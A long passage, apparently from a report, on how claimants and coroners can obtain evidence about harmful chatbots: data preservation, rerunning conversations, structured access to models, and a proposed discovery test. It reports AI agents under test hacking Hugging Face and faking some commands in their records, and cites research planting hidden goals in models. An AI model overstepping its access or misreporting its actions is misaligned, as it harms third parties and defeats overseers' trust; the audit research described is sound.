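CMS's *Transposition Time* notes that Northern Ireland must also apply the EU's liability directive. The rest of the UK keeps its own 1987 law, which has no equivalent presumptions. Britain has instead given coroners, the officials who investigate unexplained deaths, a way to get a child's online data before anyone sues.

This came about largely because of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London who killed herself in November 2017. Her family spent years trying to get her records from social media companies, and the inquest did not hear the evidence until September 2022. In her last six months, she saved, liked or shared about 16,300 posts on Instagram, about 2,100 of which concerned depression, self-harm or suicide. The coroner, Andrew Walker, concluded that she died from an act of self-harm while suffering from depression and "the negative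 effects of online content".

Coroners in England and Wales could already demand documents before the Online Safety Act 2023, but it was hard to enforce a demand against a company in California. The Act lets a coroner turn to Ofcom, the communications regulator, which can require a service to hand over information about a dead child's use of it. This can include what the child saw, how the child responded, and how the service's algorithms brought the material to them. If a company refuses, Ofcom can fine it up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

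Those powers were useless if the company had already deleted the account. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 therefore requires Ofcom, once a coroner notifies it of a child's death, to order the relevant services to keep the child's data, initially for a year. The order works only if someone contacts the coroner quickly and can say which services the child used. Ellen Roome, whose 14-year-old son Jools died in 2022, campaigned for preservation to be automatic, and the government promised in February 2026 to change the law.

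Parents can normally ask the coroner for documents relevant to the inquest, without having to prove a defect or fault. An inquest can't decide who is liable, but its evidence can help a family decide whether to sue. A coroner can also write to a company about preventing future deaths, and the company must reply. Meta and Pinterest replied to such letters after Walker's inquest.

These powers reach many chatbots but probably not all, because they apply only to services that the Online Safety Act regulates. A chatbot falls under the Act if users can share its output or their own characters with one another, or if it searches several websites, as ChatGPT can. An app that only lets a child talk privately to one invented companion, without web search, may fall outside the Act. In February 2026 the UK government said it would bring all chatbots under the Act's duties on illegal content. A change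 limited to those duties would not necessarily extend the coroner's powers, which are in a different part of the Act.

The special route through Ofcom also covers only children. If Adam Raine had lived in London, a coroner could probably have used it to ask for his chats and an account of how ChatGPT responded to them. For a 19-year-old user, a coroner would have to rely on the older powers that worked so slowly for the Russells.

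## Secure access for outside experts

A chat log shows a coroner or judge what the chatbot wrote, but not whether that answer was a rare accident or typical of the version in use, or what in the system produced it. To find out, an expert has to run the model again. The expert needs to use the weights to do this, but seldom needs a copy of them.

### What an expert could do with the model

| Method | What it requires | Reliability |
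|---|---|---|
| Rerun the conversation on the exact version | That version, with its original settings and system prompt | Good for estimating how often a harmful answer appears |
| Compare it with the version before or after | Both versions in working order | Good for showing a difference, weaker for saying which change caused it |
| Change one instruction at a time | Permission to edit the system prompt | Good, unless several instructions act together |
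| Examine internal activity | The weights, or an interface that exposes the activity | Uneven, best as a source of leads |
| Trace the behaviour to training data | The training data, and for many methods the weights | Good for copied text, poor for causes |

Rerunning a chatbot conversation cannot normally reproduce the original event. A chatbot builds its answer one short piece of text at a time. The model gives every possible next piece a probability, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. One different pick near the start can change everything that follows, so the same conversation may produce a warning on one run and dangerous advice on the next.

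Turning the randomness off does not fully solve this. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab asked an open model the same question 1,000 times with the randomness set to zero and got 80 different answers, because the server's arithmetic varied slightly with the number of other requests it was handling. After the company's engineers rewrote the software to remove this variation, all 1,000 answers were identical. An exact re-enactment is possible in principle, but only if the chatbot ran on such software at the time of the harm and the company running it recorded its random choices. Otherwise, experts can only replay the conversation many times to estimate how often the chatbot gives a harmful answer.

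### A thousand reruns on two versions

In an invented case, Martin Keller died after a health chatbot recommended a painkiller that was dangerous to take with his blood thinner. The company had updated its model a week before he asked. His family's expert runs the conversation, up to his last question, 1,000 times on the version he used and 1,000 times on the previous one. Two pharmacists mark each answer as harmful or safe without knowing which version wrote it.

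| Version | Harmful answers in 1,000 runs | Likely range of the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 10 | 0.4% to 1.6% |
| The one Keller used | 40 | 2.8% to 5.2% |

The ranges come from a standard formula, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed rate and n is the number of runs. For the version Keller used, the square root is about 0.0062, so the margin is 1.96 × 0.0062, or about 1.2 percentage points. If the two versions were equally dangerous, chance would produce a gap this wide in fewer than 1 in 10,000 such experiments.

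The log already proves that Keller got a harmful answer, though the company will point out that its chatbot gave a safe one 96% of the time. That rate matters more to whether the company should have known about the mistake. If it had run a similar conversation 1,000 times before releasing the update, it would probably have seen the mistake dozens of times.

The comparison is also evidence about causation. The updated model gave the harmful answer four times as often, so about three in four of its harmful answers would not have occurred without the update. Given the number of runs, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about two to eight. In toxic chemical cases, some American courts similarly treat exposure as the probable cause of an illness if it more than doubles the risk. The Kellers' evidence would just reach that threshold even at the low end of the range.

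In a US case, the expert should compare the version at issue with an earlier one if possible. Federal evidence rules generally bar a claimant from using a later repair to prove negligence or a defect, so a judge might exclude a comparison with the version that fixed the problem.

Small samples can mislead in either direction. If a model gives a harmful answer 4% of the time, a journalist who tries the conversation 50 times has a 13% chance of seeing none. A company that reports no harmful answers in 1,000 runs has shown only that the true rate is probably below 0.3%.

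Long conversations are harder to replay, because what the user writes depends on what the chatbot has just written. An expert can keep the recorded conversation unchanged and rerun only the next answer, or use a second model to play the user. Rerunning only the next answer is more faithful to the record, but it measures one answer at a time. If each answer had a 1% chance of encouraging self-harm, and the chances were independent, a user who received 200 answers would have an 87% chance of getting at least one that did. Simulating the user can measure the risk over a whole conversation, but its accuracy depends on how closely the simulated user resembles the real one.

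### Looking for the cause

The system prompt is a good place to start looking for the cause. If the rate of harmful answers falls from 4% to 1% when the expert deletes one sentence, such as an instruction to keep answers short, that sentence contributed to the problem. A jury can easily follow this kind of experiment. The cause is harder to isolate when several changes act together, as OpenAI suspected happened when GPT-4o became too flattering. Ten instructions that can each be present or absent give 1,024 combinations, so the expert would have to choose a few to test.

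In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued that auditors who can only send prompts will miss some failures and learn little about the causes of others. With internal access, auditors can search for failures more efficiently and study how the model arrives at an answer. The paper also asked for "outside-the-box" access to documents, code, data and internal test results.

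Evidence since then is mixed. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and challenged four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send prompts, failed. This supports the 2024 argument, but it was a single contest, and because the fourth team lacked both the weights and the training data, it is unclear which mattered more. Results from AuditBench, a 2026 collection of 56 models with planted behaviours, gave less support for internal access. An automated investigator did best with tools that only sent prompts, although tools for looking inside the models sometimes helped.

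In both experiments the researchers knew what they had planted, but an expert trying to explain one unexpected answer would start without that knowledge. The expert would record the model's internal activity as it processed Keller's conversation, look for a pattern linked to his blood thinner, and suppress or strengthen that pattern to see whether the answer changed. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) reported that a method of this kind gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts its researchers tried. A family's expert would probably do worse, with less time and less knowledge of the model.

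Tracing behaviour to training data works well for copied text. In 2025 the Allen Institute for AI released OLMoTrace, which takes an answer from one of the institute's open models and searches trillions of words of training text for exact matches within seconds. A match does not prove that the text caused the answer, and the same is true of the publishers' searches of OpenAI's data.

The training data that caused a behaviour may look unrelated to it. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a model a preference for owls and had it write lists of numbers. A second model, built from the same base, developed a stronger preference for owls after training on those lists. An investigator who read every line would have found no mention of owls. The best test of a suspected cause is to retrain the model without the suspect examples and see whether the behaviour disappears. This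 is realistic for a short round of fine-tuning but far too expensive for a large model's full training.

### Four forms of structured access

| Form | What the expert can do | What could leak | Who controls the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research interface with deeper permissions | Run chosen versions from their own office, edit system prompts, and perhaps read internal activity | Parts of the model, worked out from detailed outputs; the expert's strategy | The company logs every request, and the expert can keep copies |
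| Supervised testing on the company's machines | Run tests with staff present, or ask staff to run them | Little about the model, but most of the expert's strategy | The company, unless the terms give the expert a copy |
| Inspection room | Read code, documents and training data on an isolated computer | Whatever the expert writes down or remembers | The host |
| Secure computing enclave | Run an agreed program on a model that the expert can't see | Whatever the agreed output reveals, or more if someone breaks the hardware | Both sides can hold a signed record |

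A research interface would be enough for the Keller experiment, and the expert could repeat a test without booking a visit. The company has some reason to limit how much detail it exposes. In 2024 researchers recovered one layer from each of two older OpenAI models through OpenAI's public interface for less than $20. The pharmacists need only text answers, which reveal much less without the underlying probabilities.

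In supervised testing, the expert may be unable to confirm independently that staff loaded the right version of the model. A partial check is to rerun other conversations the victim saved from the same week and compare the answers with the originals. In an inspection room like the one in the *Times* case, the expert can read a lot but depends on the host for software, working time and backups.

A secure computing enclave is a sealed-off part of a computer's hardware. It encrypts data so that even the machine's owner cannot read it, and produces a signed statement identifying the program it ran. The company could load its model and the expert could load the tests, without either seeing the other's material. This would help claimants because a company that can see their expert's tests can start preparing its answers.

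Someone with physical access to the server can break this protection. In October 2025, an attack called TEE.fail extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD enclaves using equipment that cost less than $1,000. If the company owns the server, the expert has to trust the company not to do this. A neutral host would solve that problem, but the company would then have to send its encrypted weights to another building.

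### Why the weights should stay where they are

Companies have good reason to resist letting others copy their model weights. A model with a trillion weights, each stored in one byte, takes up a terabyte and fits on a drive the size of a phone. A thief would get the product of an extremely expensive training run and could retrain the model to stop refusing dangerous requests. The developer could not recall or repair the stolen copy. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study by the research organisation RAND, listed 38 ways to attack model weights.

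Sending a copy of the evidence to an expert's office gives attackers another target. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models and sees confidential material from their developers, described two security incidents that year. In March, attackers stole a key that let them run public models at METR's expense. In May, other attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes neither group got anything sensitive, but it called both incidents near misses. A university laboratory or small consultancy would probably be easier to attack.

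These are convincing reasons not to hand over the weights, but an expert can test the model without receiving them. The company already runs the model on its own computers for customers and can do the same for an expert. Even methods that examine the model's internal activity can run on those computers and return only the results. The objection doesn't apply to a model whose weights anyone can download, although the expert would still need the operator's system prompt, filters and settings.

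If the weights stay with the company, the expert has to verify which version is running. A hash of the weights, calculated at release and stored with an independent party, would let the expert check that the company had not substituted a safer model.

### What companies would have to keep

Ezell and colleagues propose that companies prepare for an investigation before anything goes wrong. They sort the possible causes of an incident into flaws in the system, the conditions it was working in, and errors in how it handled the task. An investigator needs different records for each. For example, a faulty filter would show up in the filter's log, and a misleading web page would show up in the text the agent retrieved.

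The proposed incident report would include the exact version, any non-sensitive settings, the tools the agent used and a redacted log. The company would keep fuller material in case investigators asked for it, including full logs, change records and the state of any tool before, during and after the agent used it. If an agent bought the wrong thing, the contents of the shopping basket at each stage could show when the mistake occurred.

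For severe incidents, Ezell and colleagues want companies to set up secure programmes that let investigators test the version of the system involved, in the same software environment. They suggest that investigators visit the company's premises or use special interfaces with technical support. They cite as a precedent the testing of OpenAI's o1 model by British and American government institutes before its release.

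The proposal specifies well what to preserve, but it depends on companies cooperating voluntarily. It acknowledges that no secure system exists for sharing such detailed data, that regulators may lack the skill to analyse it, and that private findings may never lead to public accountability. It suggests releasing part of the data or reporting regularly on trends. It does not propose letting an injured person appoint the investigator.

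A testing programme is also useless if the company has deleted the model. In February 2026 OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, while the Raine and Adams families were suing over it. A company can withdraw a model from customers without erasing it, and it has to preserve relevant evidence if it is already facing a lawsuit. But if someone connects an injury with a chatbot two years later, the company may not have been required to keep that evidence.

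Anthropic promised in November 2025 to keep the weights of every model it had released to the public for at least as long as the company exists. It gave reasons unrelated to lawsuits, including research and the possible welfare of the models. But the promise is voluntary, and the weights alone are not enough to reproduce a chatbot. The company also has to keep the software that runs the model, along with the system prompts, filters and settings used on each date. A product name is not enough to identify the version, since OpenAI changed GPT-4o several times without renaming it.

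Storing a terabyte costs little. Keeping old software running on new machines costs more, but a company could save the complete package and rebuild it only when somebody makes a claim. It should keep that package at least until the time limit for lawsuits has passed.

### Access by invitation

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe their investigation of the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI's premises, took no payment, questioned nine researchers in some depth, and reviewed about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning.

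OpenAI invited the experts back twice and gave them more data each time. For the first two visits it supplied about 285 records, selected by searching for signs of the break-in, and for the third it supplied 1,196, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. The experts say both return visits substantially deepened their understanding. An expert who gets a single visit and a set of files chosen by the company may not realise what is missing. Even complete records need checking, because in about 7% of the records the agents had faked some of the commands shown.

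But the experts could not run the model mainly responsible for the attack. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. That ruled out the most useful experiment, repeating the situation with one thing changed.

OpenAI and the experts had also agreed on seven questions, one of them added by the company. The agreed scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the quality of the company's planned remedies. If Hugging Face had sued for negligence, it would have wanted answers on all three. According to The Decoder, METR has said that a full investigation should also examine whether particular training runs caused the behaviour and whether the planned fixes would work. That could take weeks or months.

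Another investigation by METR, which did not concern an injury, shows more clearly how little an invited expert may be able to publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that from August to October Anthropic supplied test scores for unreleased models, internal training measurements and interviews with staff. Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR neither asked to try the unreleased models nor was offered them. Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before.

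METR controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could redact any information that was not already public. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to take out confidential details that might help its rivals move faster. This is a serious reason, because METR was itself worried about faster development. METR could disclose that the redactions had happened and describe which of its conclusions depended on them, but readers still have to take those conclusions largely on trust.

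Even so, METR learned things that the public could not. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic called the speed-up from AI significant but put it at less than double. According to Brinsa, the private version added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". After reading the private version, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models at that time was low. But METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also judged it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. An injured person may face a similar gap between what a company published about a product and what its staff wrote privately.

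Anthropic has since gone further and begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's, as it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The company argued that evaluators should not hold shares in a company they assess, and that it cannot publish everything they see because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. This arrangement is sensible for checking a company's general safety claims, but Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody can develop safety standards by relying on opaque judgement. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) accepted the redactions as necessary to get the report at all, and suggested that Congress subpoena the full version.

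### Who appoints the expert, and what a court can use

Under these arrangements, the company decides whom to invite and when. METR protects its independence by refusing payment, but a small nonprofit cannot investigate every death or wrongful refusal of care. The work can also be costly even when nobody charges a fee. The experts at OpenAI used about $400,000 of company-supplied computing credits in six days, mostly on AI agents that analysed an enormous volume of records. Rerunning a single conversation would cost far less, but the family would still have to pay someone to design the test and defend it in court.

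A US federal judge can appoint a neutral expert and divide the fee between the parties. Judges seldom do this, but it suits a dispute about a model. The company may accept a neutral expert more readily than one the family hired, and the family would not have to bear the whole cost. Both sides could question the expert under oath. The risk for the family is that a judge or jury may treat a neutral expert's opinion as final, even if the expert ran too few tests or tested the wrong version of the model.

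An expert invited by the company can publish only what the company doesn't redact. In a lawsuit, a protective order may bar an expert from publishing anything, but the expert can show the restricted evidence to the judge, who settles any dispute about what must stay secret. A lawsuit is usually the better route for a family that wants compensation, but an invited investigation may achieve more for a family that mainly wants to warn other people, if the company agrees to hold one.

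A published report from an invited expert is also weak evidence by itself. The other side can normally object to it as hearsay unless the author testifies, and the author would then have to defend conclusions based partly on material the court has not seen. A claimant's own expert could cite the report but would face the same difficulty. The report mainly helps the claimant decide what to request, because it may reveal that a dataset exists, who at the company understands it and what question it was used to answer.

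Companies could make invited experts' investigations much more useful to victims by preserving everything they show the experts. A claimant could later request the same files in discovery, and the company would struggle to argue that no outsider could safely examine them.

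## A proposed test for how much access a claimant should get

When a family asks for chat logs, internal test results and the model weights, a judge has to decide how much access is enough. In May 2026, Cen and colleagues proposed a three-part test for such disputes, based on thirteen cases or groups of cases about automated systems. They intend it mainly for the period before trial, when judges rule on discovery, inspections and experts' access.

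### Asking for evidence nobody has seen

Companies usually resist a request by arguing that the claimant has not shown a need for the evidence, and that they can withhold it anyway because of secrecy, privacy or cost. Together, these arguments create a circular problem because the claimant can't show why a record matters without knowing what is in it, and the company doesn't have to produce the record until the claimant shows why it matters. Cen and colleagues call this the "privatization of proof".

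They describe an example from *Kadrey v. Meta*, a copyright suit by a group of writers over Meta's Llama models. Meta's corporate witness testified that the company could not find evidence of what it had downloaded from a pirate library. Meta then produced a former employee's download logs in April 2025. The writers' lawyers learned of an internal database only because a document from Meta contained a link to it. They would have struggled to justify a request for a database they didn't know existed. By the lawyers' account, the database showed that Meta had approved taking data from known piracy sites, although its own policy team had advised against training on them. The judge ruled for Meta on fair use in June 2025, and the court did not allow further discovery until that November.

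This circularity is a bigger problem in some courts than in others. Some of the paper's starkest examples, including the TrueAllele rulings, come from criminal cases, where the civil discovery rules don't apply. In civil suits, judges have often ordered disclosure of at least part of what claimants wanted, as in *Lokken*.

The federal rules also help claimants who can't prove what the records contain before seeing them. EDRM's *Rule 26*, a page from an e-discovery organisation, reproduces the official note to the 2015 amendments. Under the note, a party that calls a request important should be able to explain how the information bears on the issues "as that party understands them", which is much less than proving what the records contain. The party with more information will often carry a heavier burden in discovery, "and properly so", according to the note. A judge who follows it has little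 reason to demand that proof before granting access.

### Seven inequalities

Cen and colleagues list seven things that an AI company typically has and its opponent lacks:

- **Models:** the weights, or at least the ability to send the model queries
- **Data:** training examples, human feedback and the questions used in tests
- **Documentation:** records of design decisions and of what the organisation knew
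- **Logs:** records of how the system behaved in use
- **Expertise:** people who can frame a precise request and check a technical claim
- **Computing power:** enough machines to run large tests
- **Infrastructure:** the software tools that make such tests practical

Disputes tend to focus on models and data, but a model is of very little use to a family that lacks the people and computers to test it.

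The paper's most useful idea is that one kind of access can often replace another. A company that refuses to hand over source code might instead offer design documents, internal test results and supervised testing. The company may prefer this arrangement, even if the tests are more work for the claimant, because less information can leak.

In one of the paper's examples, a chatbot repeats a publisher's articles and the developer attributes this to ordinary prediction from similar reporting. The publisher could query models of similar size released before and after an article appeared. If only the later models reproduce the article, ordinary prediction is a poor explanation. If the developer can no longer run the older models, it might offer a search of the training data for the article's text instead.

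Substitution works well for questions about what a system does, but much less well for questions about what a company knew. Querying a chatbot, for example, will not reveal whether an employee read a safety flag. Companies may also offer substitutes that don't address the claimant's question. Workday suggested that Derek Mobley's lawyers could buy applicant data from outside vendors for their bias analysis, but that data would not show how Workday's software had treated the people who applied through it.

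### The three steps

1. The judge compares what each side has in the seven categories. The request fails if the claimant could already prove the claim, or could not prove it even with everything the company has.
2. The judge compares the request with a baseline, which is the minimum access needed to reproduce the elements of the legal claim. The request passes if its benefit divided by its risk is at least as high as the baseline's benefit divided by the baseline's risk.
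3. The company may propose an alternative, such as a different set of records, a secure testing environment or disclosure in stages. The alternative must be functionally equivalent for what the claimant wants to prove, and must not lower the ratio that the judge accepted in Step 2. The company may also accept an adverse inference instead of giving access.

The elements of a claim are what a claimant must prove to win. For a rejected job applicant who alleges discrimination, the baseline might include queries to the screening system, the employer's instructions to it and an anonymised sample of applications. With these, an expert could check whether the system rejects one group more often than another.

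The test considers the benefit to the claimant and the risk to the company, which depends on how much damage a disclosure could do and how likely that damage is. Trade secrets therefore count in the company's favour, but they do not automatically defeat a request. Cen and colleagues left out a general exception for business confidentiality because they feared it could "swallow access altogether".

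### An invented chatbot death

The following case and its scores are invented. A 20-year-old man kills himself after months of conversations with a chatbot. His parents have the logs from his phone and sue the company for negligence. The logs can't show whether reasonable testing would have caught the dangerous answers, but an expert with the same access as the company could find out, so the parents' request for access passes Step 1.

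The judge sets the baseline as the logs plus permission to query the preserved model. The judge then scores each option's benefit and risk from 0 to 100.

| Access | Benefit | Risk | Ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline: logs and queries to the preserved model | 50 | 10 | 5 | Sets the standard |
| A copy of the weights | 80 | 40 | 2 | Fails |
| Supervised testing on the company's machines | 75 | 12 | 6.25 | Passes |
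| A two-page summary of the company's safety tests | 6 | 1 | 6 | Passes |

A copy of the weights would be more than three times as risky as supervised testing but only slightly more useful, since an expert can do most of the useful experiments without a copy.

At Step 3, the company asks to replace the supervised visits with a remote connection that logs every query. If the expert can run all the same tests and the risk falls to 11, the ratio rises to about 6.8 and the judge can accept. The company might instead offer to run the tests itself and send the results. Suppose this reduces the risk to 6 but also the benefit to 45, because the expert can't follow up on a surprising answer. The ratio is higher still, at 7.5, but the judge should refuse because the family would get less than it needs.

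### Problems with the test

The two-page summary passes Step 2 even though it proves almost nothing, because a ratio ignores scale. A tiny benefit with a tinier risk can score as well as an extensive inspection. Step 3 mostly fixes this problem. If the family has asked for supervised testing, the company can't substitute the summary, because the two are not functionally equivalent. But the judge then has to decide what the family needs without using the ratio.

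A more serious problem is that the result depends on the choice of baseline. Negligence requires proof that the company failed to take reasonable care, and queries to the model may not be enough to show that. If the judge added internal emails about safety to the baseline, its ratio would be 70/35, or 2, and the copy of the weights would now pass, although it would be no safer or more useful than before. If the original baseline had carried a risk of only 5, its ratio would have been 10 and supervised testing would have failed.

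Cen and colleagues defend the baseline as a stable reference point that guarantees the claimant some access, since a request for the baseline itself always passes Step 2. That guarantee is valuable, but the defense does not answer this objection, because it does not explain why a riskier minimum should make every other request easier to justify.

Benefit and risk don't need a common unit, because step 2 only compares one ratio with another. The judge could score both benefits in points and both risks in dollars without changing the result. The scores are the weak part of the test. Supervised testing would have failed with a benefit of 59 and passed with 60, and no judge can measure the value of evidence that precisely.

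The cost of recreating something is a poor guide to its value as evidence, even if money might seem a more objective measure. In an earlier draft, Cen and colleagues measured the benefit of access as what the claimant would have to spend to get equivalent access some other way. The published version allows other units but still explains benefit in these terms. A large model is extremely expensive to train, so its weights would get a very high benefit score even in a case where they proved nothing new. Other evidence, such as a two-year-old safety flag, has no such cost to measure because nobody can recreate it at any price.

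Cen and colleagues give two reasons for not using the chance of proving the claim instead. Nobody can determine that chance in advance, and Step 3 keeps access to a minimum even if the judge has overestimated the benefit. But Step 3 helps only if the company can find a safer way to provide equivalent access, so the difficulty of measuring benefit remains.

Their first reason is also a problem for Step 1, which asks the judge whether the claimant could prove the case with all the company's evidence. The judge hasn't seen that evidence either. Read literally, Step 1 would require claimants to have the evidence before they could get access to it, which is the problem the test is supposed to solve. The paper's examples require much less. A rejected applicant passes because she has a recognised legal claim and some initial evidence, while the employer holds the rest. Judges should therefore ask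 whether the records could prove the claim if they contained what the claimant suspects, which would answer most of the objection.

The formula also leaves out everyone except the two parties. It counts other users' privacy only as far as disclosure would hurt the company, yet privacy was the main objection to producing 20 million conversations in the *Times* case. A company can propose de-identification in Step 3, but its interests may differ from its users', so the judge should add the risk to users separately. The ratio also omits the public benefit of exposing a dangerous product.

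### Ordinary proportionality and the Zubulake factors

In the invented case, the copy of the weights has a benefit of 80 and a risk of 40. Because the benefit is larger, the request might satisfy that part of the ordinary proportionality rule even though it fails the new test. A judge could still refuse the request for other reasons, but the three-part test may not always give claimants more access than the ordinary rule.

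Cen and colleagues compare their test to one from a sex discrimination suit. Laura Zubulake, a saleswoman at UBS, claimed the bank had treated her unfairly because she was a woman and fired her for complaining. UBS produced about 100 pages of emails and insisted this was everything. But Zubulake had about 450 pages of her own, which strongly suggested that more existed. The rest were on backup tapes, which took about five days each to restore.

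Scheindlin (2003), in *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg LLC*, recognised the same circle. Earlier decisions had made claimants pay for such searches unless they could show that the emails were likely to be a "gold mine". Scheindlin, the federal judge in the case, observed that "such proof will rarely exist in advance". She ordered UBS to restore five tapes of Zubulake's choice at its own expense, and set out seven factors for deciding who should pay for the rest, roughly in order of importance:

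1. how closely the request targets relevant information
2. whether the information is available elsewhere
3. the cost compared with the amount at stake
4. the cost compared with each side's resources
5. each side's ability and incentive to control the cost
6. the importance of the issues
7. the benefit of the information to each side

The sample cost $19,003 and produced about 600 relevant emails, according to *Zubulake III* (2004), a summary of the next ruling. UBS estimated that the remaining tapes would cost $273,649, including $165,955 to restore and search them. Scheindlin ordered Zubulake to pay 25% of the restoration costs, or about $41,000 on that estimate. By then UBS had reduced its count of relevant tapes from 94 to 77, according to the later opinion in *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg LLC*.

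The comparison with the three-part test is looser than Cen and colleagues suggest. Scheindlin used the factors to decide who would pay, having already held that Zubulake was entitled to relevant emails. Cen and colleagues write that the court used the factors to assess whether to restore the emails. Scheindlin also warned against applying them mechanically and thought the importance of a case could occasionally outweigh everything else. A fixed ratio leaves less room for such judgement.

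Her use of a sample would considerably improve the new test. In the invented case, the judge could first let the expert replay the son's last conversation 100 times under supervision. If dangerous answers appeared repeatedly, the judge would have evidence that further testing would be useful. If none appeared, the company would have a better argument for stopping there. Either way, the parties would know what the replays cost.

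The three-part test has no rule on who pays, although expertise and computing power are two of its seven inequalities. Zubulake had earned about $500,000 a year and estimated her claim could be worth as much as $13 million, but a bill of $41,000 could end a poorer family's case. Scheindlin warned that "cost-shifting may effectively end discovery" when individuals sue large corporations. The 2015 note says the party that produces the evidence should ordinarily pay. Judges using the test should keep that presumption, and could also order the company to provide the computing power for supervised tests.

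### Use in court

A judge could adopt the test without waiting for a new rule, as Scheindlin did with her factors. No court appears to have done so yet, although rulings on access to evidence are often hard to find in court dockets.

A court that adopted the test could apply it only once a lawsuit had reached a dispute over evidence. In *Anderson v. TikTok*, a mother sued after her ten-year-old daughter died in December 2021 attempting a "Blackout Challenge" that the app had recommended. A trial judge dismissed the case in 2022, and an appeals court revived it in August 2024. Discovery had still not begun when Cen and colleagues wrote about the case in 2026.

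Stewart (2026), an independent researcher, proposed in March that people should get evidence before litigation, including in administrative appeals and workplace disputes. That would help people who want to contest a decision but can't afford to sue. It would also let some people find out whether they have a case before paying a lawyer to bring it.
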